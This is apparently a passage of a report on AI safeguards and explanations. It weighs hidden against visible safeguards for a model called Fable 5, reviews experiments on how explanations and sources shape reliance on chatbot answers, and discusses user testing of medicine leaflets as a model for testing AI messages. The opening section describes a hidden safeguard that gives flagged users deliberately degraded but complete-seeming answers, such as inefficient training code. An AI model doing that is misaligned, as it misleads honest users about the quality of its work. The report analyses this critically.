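Both arguments can be right, because the case for concealment is about how many honest users the safeguard affects, and the case against is about how badly it affects them. Suppose a hidden safeguard makes *m* mistakes with an average harm of *D* each, and a visible one makes *n* mistakes with an average harm of *V* each. If both stop the same amount of misuse, hiding the safeguard is better for honest users when *mD* is less than *nV*.

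Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic means 300 requests in every million. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose 30 of the 300 are mistakes, and a visible safeguard would have to flag 3,000 requests to catch the same 270 real cases. The visible safeguard would then make 2,730 mistakes, 91 times as many. If each of those wastes ten minutes of a user's time, the hidden safeguard does less harm as long as each of its mistakes wastes less than about 15 hours. Concealment could therefore, in principle, be better for honest users as a group.

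### When the safeguard flags the wrong person

Suppose a university researcher is training a small model to summarize hospital notes and asks Fable 5 how to spread the work over several computers. The safeguard mistakes her for someone building a frontier model. If the safeguard is hidden, she might get code that runs but wastes half the computing time. She could easily decide that her budget is too small and abandon a project that would have worked, losing far more than 15 hours. Goldman quotes a similar complaint from Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, who imagined Claude "becoming a bit dumb" when asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease.

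In the visible version, Opus answers, and the code is labeled with its name. The researcher can compare the code with another model's, ask a colleague, or report the block. She still doesn't know what triggered the block, and she may feel the company has accused her of something. But she has a reason to look for a better answer before she gives up.

A hidden mistake would do much less harm to someone who never used the answer, such as a student who asked out of curiosity. The average harm depends on how many people act on what they read. People who ask for help building a training system often intend to build one, so hiding the safeguard was particularly risky for the honest users it was likely to catch.

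Hidden safeguards also make it harder for Anthropic to find its mistakes. The company launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, but those users could see the switches and complain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company retrained the check to allow more harmless questions, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic still expects some false positives and asks users for feedback. Researchers whom the hidden safeguard wrongly flagged couldn't know they had been affected, so they would have had no reason to send any. They were also the people best placed to contradict Anthropic's statement that invisible safeguards allowed "very few false positives."

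It's also unclear how much protection the secrecy provided. Anthropic had published the policy, so anyone building a frontier model knew to distrust Fable 5's answers, and engineers who build such models routinely test whether their code performs well. Companies can also discourage repeated attempts without hiding a safeguard. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those about biology and frontier models, to disrupt coordinated attacks. But an honest researcher would then have to pay for a request that the safeguard had blocked by mistake.

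Hiding a refusal looks most attractive when a user is planning violence and might go elsewhere if refused openly, but a mistake in such a case could be disastrous. A father whose daughter has just swallowed poison may phrase his question about it much as a poisoner would. If the chatbot gives him a vague answer that sounds complete, he may wait to see whether she gets worse. If it says that it can't help with this and that he should call emergency services, he knows what to do, and a poisoner would learn nothing about the poison from the same reply.

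For the hospital researcher, a short notice might be enough: "A safety check limited this answer. The check may be wrong, so compare the answer with another source before you rely on it." Users would learn that something triggered the check but not what it was, so the safeguard would still have to withstand probing. When Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its checks.

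## Explanations of AI answers

Chatbots usually support their answers with facts or a chain of reasoning, and users may use these to judge how far to trust an answer. Whether they should depends on what the explanations help them understand.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The chatbot answers no and explains that Brazil has roughly 213 million of the continent's about 440 million people, or 48%.

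| What she might understand | A question she could then answer |
|---|---|
| The subject | Roughly what share of South Americans live in Brazil? |
| Why the system gave this answer | Did it work from those figures, or find them afterward? |
| When the system is likely to be wrong | Can she trust its next answer, about which mammals lay eggs? |

The explanation helps her with the question about Brazil but not with the other two. It comes from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers got it by asking ChatGPT why "no" was the correct answer. They also asked why "yes" was correct, and got an explanation with nearly the same figures and the opposite conclusion. They had picked both answers in advance, so neither explanation shows how an AI system reached its answer. The fictional system in the experiment was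 also wrong half the time, and a participant could learn true facts about Brazil without getting any better at telling which of its answers were wrong.

### How reasons and sources affect reliance

In the experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from this system, called Theta. Kim and colleagues varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer, and whether it gave three links to sources. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's and how many of their final answers were right overall.

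| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by almost five when it was wrong. They also made people more confident after a wrong answer (5.47 out of 7, compared with 4.92), and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. Some of this may be due to length, which can raise confidence by itself.

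When Theta gave answers without explanations, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to be the plausible ones. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often users accept errors on ordinary questions.

Sources without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants got 37% of the questions right if they opened a link and 24% if they had links but ignored them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may explain only part of this difference. The links were also all real and mostly accurate, whereas irrelevant or invented ones could make a wrong answer look well supported.

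Whether a chatbot should give an explanation as well as sources depends on how often the chatbot is right. In this experiment, adding an explanation raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. At those rates, explanations produce more right answers overall if the system is right more than about 57% of the time. Many chatbots are right much more often than that on everyday questions. But the gain comes from persuading people to agree more often, and a user who agreed with everything would gain even more. The average also gives a wrong answer about Brazil the same weight as a wrong answer about a drug dose.

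Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the explanation for answering "yes" to a question about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million, about half of the continent's 430 million. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

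### Checking an answer against its source

Companies that use AI to extract facts from documents often rely on staff to catch its mistakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of helping people spot these errors. They gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, picked by a standard search method. The third saw an explanation written by an AI model.

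| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Errors caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The share of errors caught can be calculated from the rows above it. If 30% of answers are wrong and people catch a share *d* of them, the share of correct judgments minus the share of answers accepted equals 0.3(2*d* − 1). For people who saw the model's explanation, this difference is −5.7 points, so they caught about 41% of errors. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group was significantly worse at spotting errors than either of the other groups.

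The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so a company that compared only accuracy and speed might choose the explanations, which were fastest. People who saw explanations accepted about 98% of the right answers, which hid their failure to catch the wrong ones. That failure would be even harder to see if fewer answers were wrong. At an error rate of 5%, if people behaved the same way, those with explanations would be about 95% accurate and those with passages 84%, even though those with passages would still catch twice as many errors.

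The instructions may have made the explanations more persuasive. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to defer to what they thought was an independent check. But the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, though its explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong one anyway. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the explanation did significantly worse than people with the full article.

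### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers can test whether people understand an AI system by asking them to predict its behavior. In a forward-simulation test, participants see a new case and predict the system's answer, whether or not they think that answer is right. In a variant that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls counterfactual simulation, they first see the system's answer to one question and then predict its answer to an altered version. If participants predict better after seeing explanations, they have learned something about the system from those explanations.

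ChatGPT did not correct the saver's mistaken £25,000 allowance. A researcher could show her that conversation and ask what ChatGPT would do if she typed £30,000 instead. If she predicts that it would probably advise her on investing £30,000, she has understood that ChatGPT may not correct a wrong allowance, which an explanation about cash and shares would not reveal.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a version of the test with New York apartment prices. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated prices, most of them with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two features of the apartment or all eight, and people could see either the formula itself or only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But on typical apartments they followed its predictions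 no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature formula did, although following the predictions would have made them more accurate.

Seeing the formula also made it harder for people to correct one of its large mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

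A chatbot can't be described by a short formula, so its users have to learn from what it writes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of those questions. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. People predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them. Guessing would get about 50% right.

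Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's answers, but the gain is two more correct predictions in every 100. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes they misled people. One participant expected the model to call police officers' work dangerous because an explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

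### Feeling that one understands

The volunteers' confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes psychological research by Rozenblit and Keil on a similar effect, the "illusion of explanatory depth," in which people believe they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. It also cites a study by Chromik and colleagues, who found that people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions poorly.

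An explanation can seem to show how an AI reached its answer even if it has nothing to do with how the system worked. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had the AI model DeepSeek R1 answer hard science and math problems, then had a different model write arguments for its answers. Participants rated these arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek R1's own reasoning.

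Explanations can also make people's idea of a system's limits less accurate. For *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to judge AI systems that answered questions about pictures. The participants saw every picture in color, but the systems had received half of them in gray, and the researchers chose gray pictures that had led to wrong answers. For those pictures, people who saw only the answers rated the systems' ability to recognize colors at about 1.7 out of 5 on average, while people who also saw explanations rated it at about 2.2.

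The explanations misled people about the very ability the systems had lost, though not badly, since both ratings are low. One system answered that a summer scene showed fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry." It couldn't detect green and had presumably inferred the color from what trees usually look like, but a reader looking at the green trees would naturally think it could see the color.

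### Reasoning steps on the screen

Many newer AI models write out long reasoning before they answer. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of this reasoning, while DeepSeek R1 shows the full text. To test how seeing such text affects users, they recruited people who had finished high school and gave them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, and the AI's answers were right half the time. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right.

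| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that displayed reasoning increases acceptance of answers whether or not they are correct. Showing arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. But each group had only 25 people, who saw four wrong answers each, so the seven-point improvement is about seven judgments and could easily be luck.

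It is also unclear how carefully people read a model's reasoning steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who agreed more with a model's conclusion were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning. They may have checked the conclusion against their own opinion and skimmed the reasoning.

Even careful readers can be wrong about which steps in an AI's reasoning mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took a model's reasoning about easy math problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted one had influenced it. They asked 80 university graduates to pick the influential sentence out of four. The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%.

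One problem was about a man who runs 60-meter sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" and turned to something else. A reader would probably pick the earlier sentence that restated the problem and mentioned the 60 meters.

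This test is demanding, and someone who followed the math perfectly could still fail it, because the 60 meters also appeared in the original problem and the model could find it there without the earlier sentence. Levy and colleagues show that people can't reliably tell from the text how it influenced the model, but not that they misunderstand the argument in it.

The distinction matters if the displayed steps don't reflect how the model produced its answer. A reader can still check them as an argument. If a chatbot multiplies nine sprints by 60 meters and gets 540, the calculation is right even if the model reproduced the answer from its training data. But the steps would be poor evidence of how the system will treat other cases. Suppose an AI system rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, when the decision actually depended on her address. She could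 confirm that her income is low and still be wrong to think that a raise would get her the loan. A legal right to an explanation would do little for her if the explanation gave the wrong reason.

Many users don't make this distinction. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses described, at least somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers, especially when they included sources or numbered steps. Some who knew more about AI disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was trained to give answers that "look like an explanation."

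### When explanations help people find errors

Some explanations help people catch mistakes. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 American undergraduates AI-written solutions to grade-school math problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive displays that summarized the problem, gave each quantity its own color and let them step through the solution. One display presented the solution as a diagram and another as simple computer code.

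Students who read the text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% for the interactive displays. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, and a display that only made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. But students also had to identify the wrong step. They found it 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the diagram, a difference that suspicion alone can't explain. They were no slower with the interactive displays.

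*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. This could account for much of the conflicting evidence. In the paper's example, an AI system says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws the route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the system found the route.

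Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and classified each explanation by whether it allowed this kind of checking. Five did, and in all five cases people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld made the classifications themselves and could see how each experiment had turned out. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

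The newer experiments mostly fit the condition, if it includes the effort of checking. The math students all saw the same steps, and the interactive displays only made errors easier to find. The passages about threatened animals let people compare an answer with the article's own words faster than they could by searching the whole article. The model's explanation was even quicker to read, but it gave them only another AI's opinion. Theta's consistent explanations cited facts that most people couldn't check on the spot, while the contradictory ones contained the evidence against them. Links let people check Theta's answers, but most people never opened one.

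The saver needs something similar. An explanation of why she should split her £25,000 between cash and shares doesn't help her check the limit. If the chatbot quoted the sentence on the tax authority's website that gives this year's limit, she could see the problem in seconds without opening a link. The quotation must be genuine and current, so the chatbot's software should copy it from the website rather than let the model write it.

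Some answers are hard to check no matter how they are explained. If an AI system predicts that a prisoner will commit another crime, it can list his age and past convictions, but nobody can confirm the prediction from that list. The most useful thing it could add is how often its predictions about similar people have been wrong.

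## Medicine leaflets tested on readers, and how AI messages could be tested

Every medicine sold in the European Union comes with a leaflet about what it is for, how to take it and what can go wrong. For medicines approved since October 30, 2005, EU law has required the leaflet to "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups." The law doesn't specify a method, but companies nearly always choose user testing, in which people who might need the medicine look up facts in the leaflet and explain them. *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial* (Knapp, Raynor and colleagues, 2009) reports that a new drug can't go on sale until its leaflet has passed this testing. British law also calls for evidence of consultation with patients, according to MHRA's *Best practice guidance on patient information leaflets*.

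### How a leaflet passes

The European Commission described one way to run a user test in a 2009 guideline. AKPPM's *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025) is the copy that Kosovo's medicines agency publishes. The steps are:

1. The company decides which facts readers most need, such as serious side effects and how to take the medicine. It writes 12 to 15 questions about them, with the answers it expects.
2. It tries out the questions on three to six people.
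3. An interviewer meets ten potential users one at a time and asks the questions aloud. For each question, the user finds the passage in the leaflet and then explains it in her own words or describes what she would do.
4. The company revises the leaflet wherever people got lost or misunderstood, and tests it on new people until a group of ten does well enough.
5. Ten more people test the final version, which makes 20 in all.

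Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part in the tests. The guideline encourages companies to include people who find written information difficult. The questions can't be trivial, and they must use different words from the leaflet so that nobody can answer by matching phrases.

For a leaflet to pass, 90% of participants must find a fact, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. That is 81% of all participants, or 16 out of 20 under the guideline. The leaflet has to reach 16 on every question, so a perfect score on the storage question can't make up for a failure on the overdose question.

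People can find a fact in a leaflet without understanding it. In Effortmark's *Usability as a legal requirement*, a usability consultant recalls testing the leaflet for a medical cream that had to stay below 25 degrees Celsius. People found the temperature easily but didn't know whether to keep the cream in the fridge or an ordinary cupboard.

In the slides *User test*, Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines regulator, defines understanding as "acting properly." Sherwood warns against yes-or-no questions and questions to which "talk to your doctor" is a good answer. Someone could give that answer to many questions about any medicine without reading the leaflet. A question about a chatbot's notice would have the same weakness if "I'd check it" counted as a correct answer.

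The EU is replacing the directive that contains the rule. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the new legislation enters into force on December 23, 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028. Authorities will probably keep their strongest sanction, refusing to approve a medicine, because the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires them to use it when a leaflet breaks the directive's rules.

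### What 16 out of 20 can show

If 16 of 20 readers find and understand a fact, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar readers who would do so is about 56% to 94%. A leaflet can therefore pass the test on a question that more than 40% of readers would get wrong. The table shows how likely a leaflet is to pass for different shares of readers who understand it. The last column assumes 15 equally difficult questions with independent results.

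| True share who find and understand the fact | Chance of passing on one question | Chance of passing on all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Almost none |
| 70% | 24% | Almost none |
| 80% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 96% | 52% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 96% |

The test is stricter than the 81% suggests because the leaflet has to pass on every question. A leaflet that 80% of readers understand on each point would almost certainly fail on at least one question. Poor readers tend to struggle with several questions, so the results aren't independent, and passing is somewhat easier than the last column implies.

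A single bad passage in a good leaflet is the bigger worry. If only 70% of readers understand the instructions for a missed dose, the question about them has a 24% chance of passing in a test of 20 people. If it fails, the company revises the passage and tests again. Even if the revisions do not improve understanding, the question has a 56% chance of passing at least once in three separate tests.

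Small groups are much better for finding faults than for proving that none remain. If 30% of readers misunderstand a passage, there is a 97% chance that at least one reader in a group of ten will misunderstand it, and the interviewer can then ask what went wrong. If only 5% misunderstand it, the chance falls to 40%. For a medicine that a million people take, 50,000 people could misunderstand a passage with that error rate.

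The pass mark also doesn't depend on which readers fail. If four of the 20 participants are weak readers, all four could get every question wrong and the leaflet would still pass if the other 16 got everything right.

### A randomized trial of a tested information sheet

Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it...*, examined whether user testing improves a text. They tested the ten-page information sheet from a British trial of leukemia treatments on 20 members of the public aged 55 or over. They rewrote it, tested the new version on ten more people, revised it again and tested it on another 20. The final version had a contents list, a summary on the front page, clearer headings and shorter sentences. The only information they removed was repetition.

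Then they randomly assigned 123 new people to the original sheet or the revised one. Everyone received the sheet at least a day before the interview and could look at it while answering. The table covers the 116 people who completed the interview.

| | Original sheet (55 people) | Revised sheet (61 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found and understood all 21 facts | 14.5% | 65.6% |
| Found and understood what the trial was trying to find out | 33% | 80% |
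| Answers not found | 9.4% | 2.2% |
| Answers found but not understood | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Minutes needed for the 21 questions | 42.4 | 26.4 |

Most of the improvement came from people finding the information more often. They understood nearly everything they found in either version, and the small difference in understanding was not statistically significant. The headings and layout may therefore have mattered more than the simpler words, although the trial didn't test them separately.

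All seven people who dropped out were in the group with the original sheet. This hardly affects the result, because even if all seven had got everything right, that group's score would have risen only to 24%. A more serious limitation is that Knapp and colleagues had used the same 21 questions to decide what to revise. The trial therefore shows that they improved the sheet on those points, but not whether readers also got better at finding other facts. Raynor was also a director of a company that sells this kind of testing.

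The original sheet would have failed the 80% standard on four of 21 questions. The revised sheet would have met it on every question, though only just on the purpose of the trial, but a third of its readers missed at least one fact. A patient needs all the facts that bear on her decision, so measuring the share of readers who get each fact right can make a document look better than it is.

User testing can also miss the misunderstandings that matter most in clinical trials. When readers were asked how the trial would decide who got which treatment, 52 of 55 found and understood the answer in the original sheet, and all 61 did in the revised one. In studies of real participants, only about half understood randomization. The test readers had the sheet in front of them and were imagining that they had leukemia. The psychiatric patient who hoped that his own treatment wouldn't depend on chance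 might also have answered the question correctly.

A user test also cannot show that a simpler text has become less accurate. Knapp and colleagues replaced "disease going into complete remission" with "getting rid of the leukemia." Doctors use "complete remission" when they can no longer detect the leukemia, but it can still come back. A reader who took the new phrase to mean a cure might have understood the wording correctly.

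### Who takes the test, and in what language

The guideline gives only general advice on recruiting readers, and companies may test their own leaflets. In *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, Pelizzari (2024) argues that companies can end up testing on unrepresentative readers and have an interest in good results. Pelizzari wants independent testers and samples that include set numbers of people from different groups.

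The evidence for bias is indirect, since it comes mostly from studies of industry-funded drug research and not from comparisons of company-run and independent user tests. But a company could easily recruit too many good readers without meaning to, because people who answer an advertisement for a reading study are probably more comfortable with documents than people who don't.

Even researchers who seek out less educated readers can exclude the weakest ones. In *Development and evaluation of user-tested Thai patient information leaflets* (2019), Jarernsiripornkul, Phueanpinit and colleagues recruited people with no more than a secondary education to test leaflets for four painkillers. But they first asked each person to read a short article and explain it, and excluded anyone who couldn't.

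The researchers' tests caught a fault that an expert might have missed. Readers looking up who shouldn't take the drug often gave the precautions for people who could take it. The researchers changed "When" to "Who" in the heading "When should you not use this drug?" After this and other changes, all four leaflets passed.

Jarernsiripornkul and colleagues then gave the leaflets to hospital patients who were taking the drugs. Among the 688 who returned a second questionnaire a month later, the average score on ten questions rose from 6.22 to 8.42. The study had no comparison group, and people answered at home, where they could look at the leaflet. Patients with more education gained the most, so the leaflets may have widened the gap between strong and weak readers.

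Pelizzari's criticism of translation is harder to answer. The guideline normally requires a test in only one language, and the company is then responsible for faithful translations. A Greek or Finnish patient may therefore depend on a leaflet that no Greek or Finnish reader has tested. One mistranslated word could undo the Thai change from "When" to "Who". Pelizzari recommends testing each translation and checking it by translating it back into the original language, but acknowledges that this would slow approval. A less demanding option would be to test every translation but ask readers only the questions about serious harm.

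### From saying the words to doing the right thing

A user test asks readers to find a fact, explain it and describe what they would do. Researchers can test understanding with easier or harder tasks, and the choice can change the result a great deal. The table lists six measures, starting with the one that gives the weakest evidence that a reader can apply a message to her own situation. In the examples, a chatbot says it isn't sure the £20,000 Isa limit still applies this year.

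| Measure | What the researcher does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks whether she understood | People who have misunderstood usually don't know it |
| Recall | Hides the message and asks what it said | She can repeat words that mean nothing to her, or forget words she understood |
| Restating | Asks her to explain it in her own words | She may explain it correctly without seeing what to do |
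| Demonstration | Asks her to show how she would check the limit | She may know the routine but not the reason for it |
| New case | Gives the same caveat about a pension limit and asks what to do | She may fail because she knows nothing about pensions |
| Observed behavior | Records whether she checks before she moves her money | She may check out of habit, or understand and not bother |

Observed behavior is last in the table because it is closest to the harm, but it isn't always the best evidence of understanding. For example, many Chrome users turned back from risky sites because of a blue button. A company should record behavior to learn whether a message works, but it also needs one of the other three measures to learn why.

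*Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels* (2006) shows how far two of these measures can differ. Davis, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 395 patients at American clinics that mostly served poor people. One label read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily." Patients first explained the instruction, then counted out the pills they would take in a day.

| Patient's reading level | Explained the instruction correctly | Counted out four pills |
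|---|---|---|
| Sixth grade or below | 71% | 35% |
| Seventh or eighth grade | 84% | 63% |
| Ninth grade or above | 89% | 80% |

Half of the weakest readers who could explain the instruction apparently couldn't carry it out. Among the strongest readers, the shares who could explain it and who could carry it out differed by only nine percentage points. A researcher who tested only educated people, and only asked them to explain the instruction, would have concluded that the label was fine.

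Counting out a day's pills takes some arithmetic that taking them doesn't. A patient who takes two in the morning and two at night is safe, even if she can't say that this makes four. Some people may also have counted out a single dose instead of a full day's pills. A pillbox with compartments for morning and night might have made a better test. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a correct paraphrase as proof that someone can act on a message.

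### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A chatbot's answer can fail in more ways than a label, because the user also has to ask the right question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or to a control group that used any method they normally would, such as a search engine.

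When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right action at most 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a condition, which the control group did about 47% of the time.

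Some of the loss happened before the models answered, because users left out symptoms. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. Users evidently failed to pick it out or didn't believe it. Misunderstanding the text can't fully explain this, because the models often suggested wrong conditions too and left users to choose between them.

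The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in spring 2024. Current models know more medicine and may be better at asking about missing symptoms, so these figures don't show how often chatbots fail today. But better medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, because the models already got nearly 95% of the conditions right without a user.

Bean and colleagues also had AI models play the users. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results poorly predicted which conversations real people would find difficult. A simulated user reads every word and doesn't get bored or frightened. It may also describe symptoms in a way that is easy for another model to interpret.

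Simulated readers could still save some time at the start of a user test. If a model can't find the answer to a question in a leaflet, the question or the leaflet probably has a fault, which the company can fix before paying people to take the test. But if the model does find the answer, that is weak evidence that a tired person with a headache will understand the leaflet.

### What the law asks of AI messages

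The EU's AI Act and Britain's Consumer Duty both set standards for how clearly companies communicate, but they protect different readers. The Consumer Duty is a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator.

| Rule | Who should understand | Standard | Tests on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on medicine leaflets | Patients and carers | Legible, clear and easy to use | Required, by user testing or another justified method |
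| AI Act, Article 13 | Organizations that use high-risk AI systems | Instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People dealing directly with an AI system | Clear notice that it is AI, unless this is obvious | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by certain high-risk AI decisions | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required |
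| Consumer Duty | Customers of financial firms | Communications that customers are likely to understand | Required where appropriate |

Under Article 13, the maker of a system that scores loan applications has to write instructions the bank can understand. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the bank. If the bank sends her an explanation that most applicants misread, she could argue that it wasn't clear, but the Act doesn't require the bank to check in advance whether applicants understand it.

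The 2024 version of the Act set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for all three articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties on makers of high-risk systems, including Article 13. For systems such as loan scoring, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest.

The Consumer Duty comes closest to the rule on leaflets. Since July 2023 it has applied to products on sale, and it requires firms to test communications before using them, where appropriate, and to monitor their effects afterward. But it doesn't specify a number of readers or a pass mark, and firms have some discretion over which messages need testing. It would cover a chatbot on the website of the saver's bank but not ChatGPT, even though a wrong answer from ChatGPT about the same Isa could cost her just as much.

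### A test for one refusal

Suppose a company wants to test how its chatbot declines to say whether two medicines are safe together. A woman with a bad back asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The chatbot replies, "I can't tell whether that's safe for you, because it depends on your kidneys and your other medicines. Ask a pharmacist before you take any."

The company first writes down what readers should understand, and then a question for each point.

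| Question | Right answer | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did you find out about taking the two together? | It may or may not be safe for her | She takes the reply as a yes or a no |
| Why didn't the chatbot tell you? | It doesn't know enough about her health | She thinks nobody knows, or that she asked something forbidden |
| It's Sunday evening and you have ibuprofen in the cupboard. What do you do? | Wait until she has asked a pharmacist or other professional | She takes one to be going on with, or stops her blood pressure tablets |
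| Your brother takes the same tablets and has used ibuprofen for years. What does that tell you? | Very little, because his health may differ | She can repeat the reason but can't use it |

Somebody who hadn't read the reply could still get the third question right, because "ask a pharmacist" is a sensible answer to almost any question about medicines. Sherwood warns about this weakness. The first and fourth questions are meant to identify people who haven't read the reply.

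To find faults in the message, the company first tries the questions on a few people, then tests the message on ten people at a time, revising it after each round. In *Clinical Trial Results Summary for Laypersons*, Raynor and colleagues had people of differing health literacy read a document on screen, because the public would see it that way. The chatbot's testers should likewise show the refusal on a phone, in the middle of an ordinary conversation. If several people say that no pharmacy is open on Sunday evening, the message might need to mention a telephone advice line.

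The final test needs more than 20 people. The company could hire an outside tester to recruit 200, half of them weak readers. A short reading test would sort people into the two groups without excluding anyone, and the interviewer could read the questions aloud. The tester should also add some questions that the writers haven't seen, so that the writers can't tailor the message to the test.

The pass mark could be 89 correct answers out of 100 on every question, in each group of readers. A score of 89 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 94%, so the company could be fairly sure that at least four in five readers understood. The mark is a judgment, and a company might set it higher for messages about overdoses and lower for film recommendations. A message that 95% of readers understand would almost always pass on a given question, and one that 90% understand would pass about 70%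 of the time.

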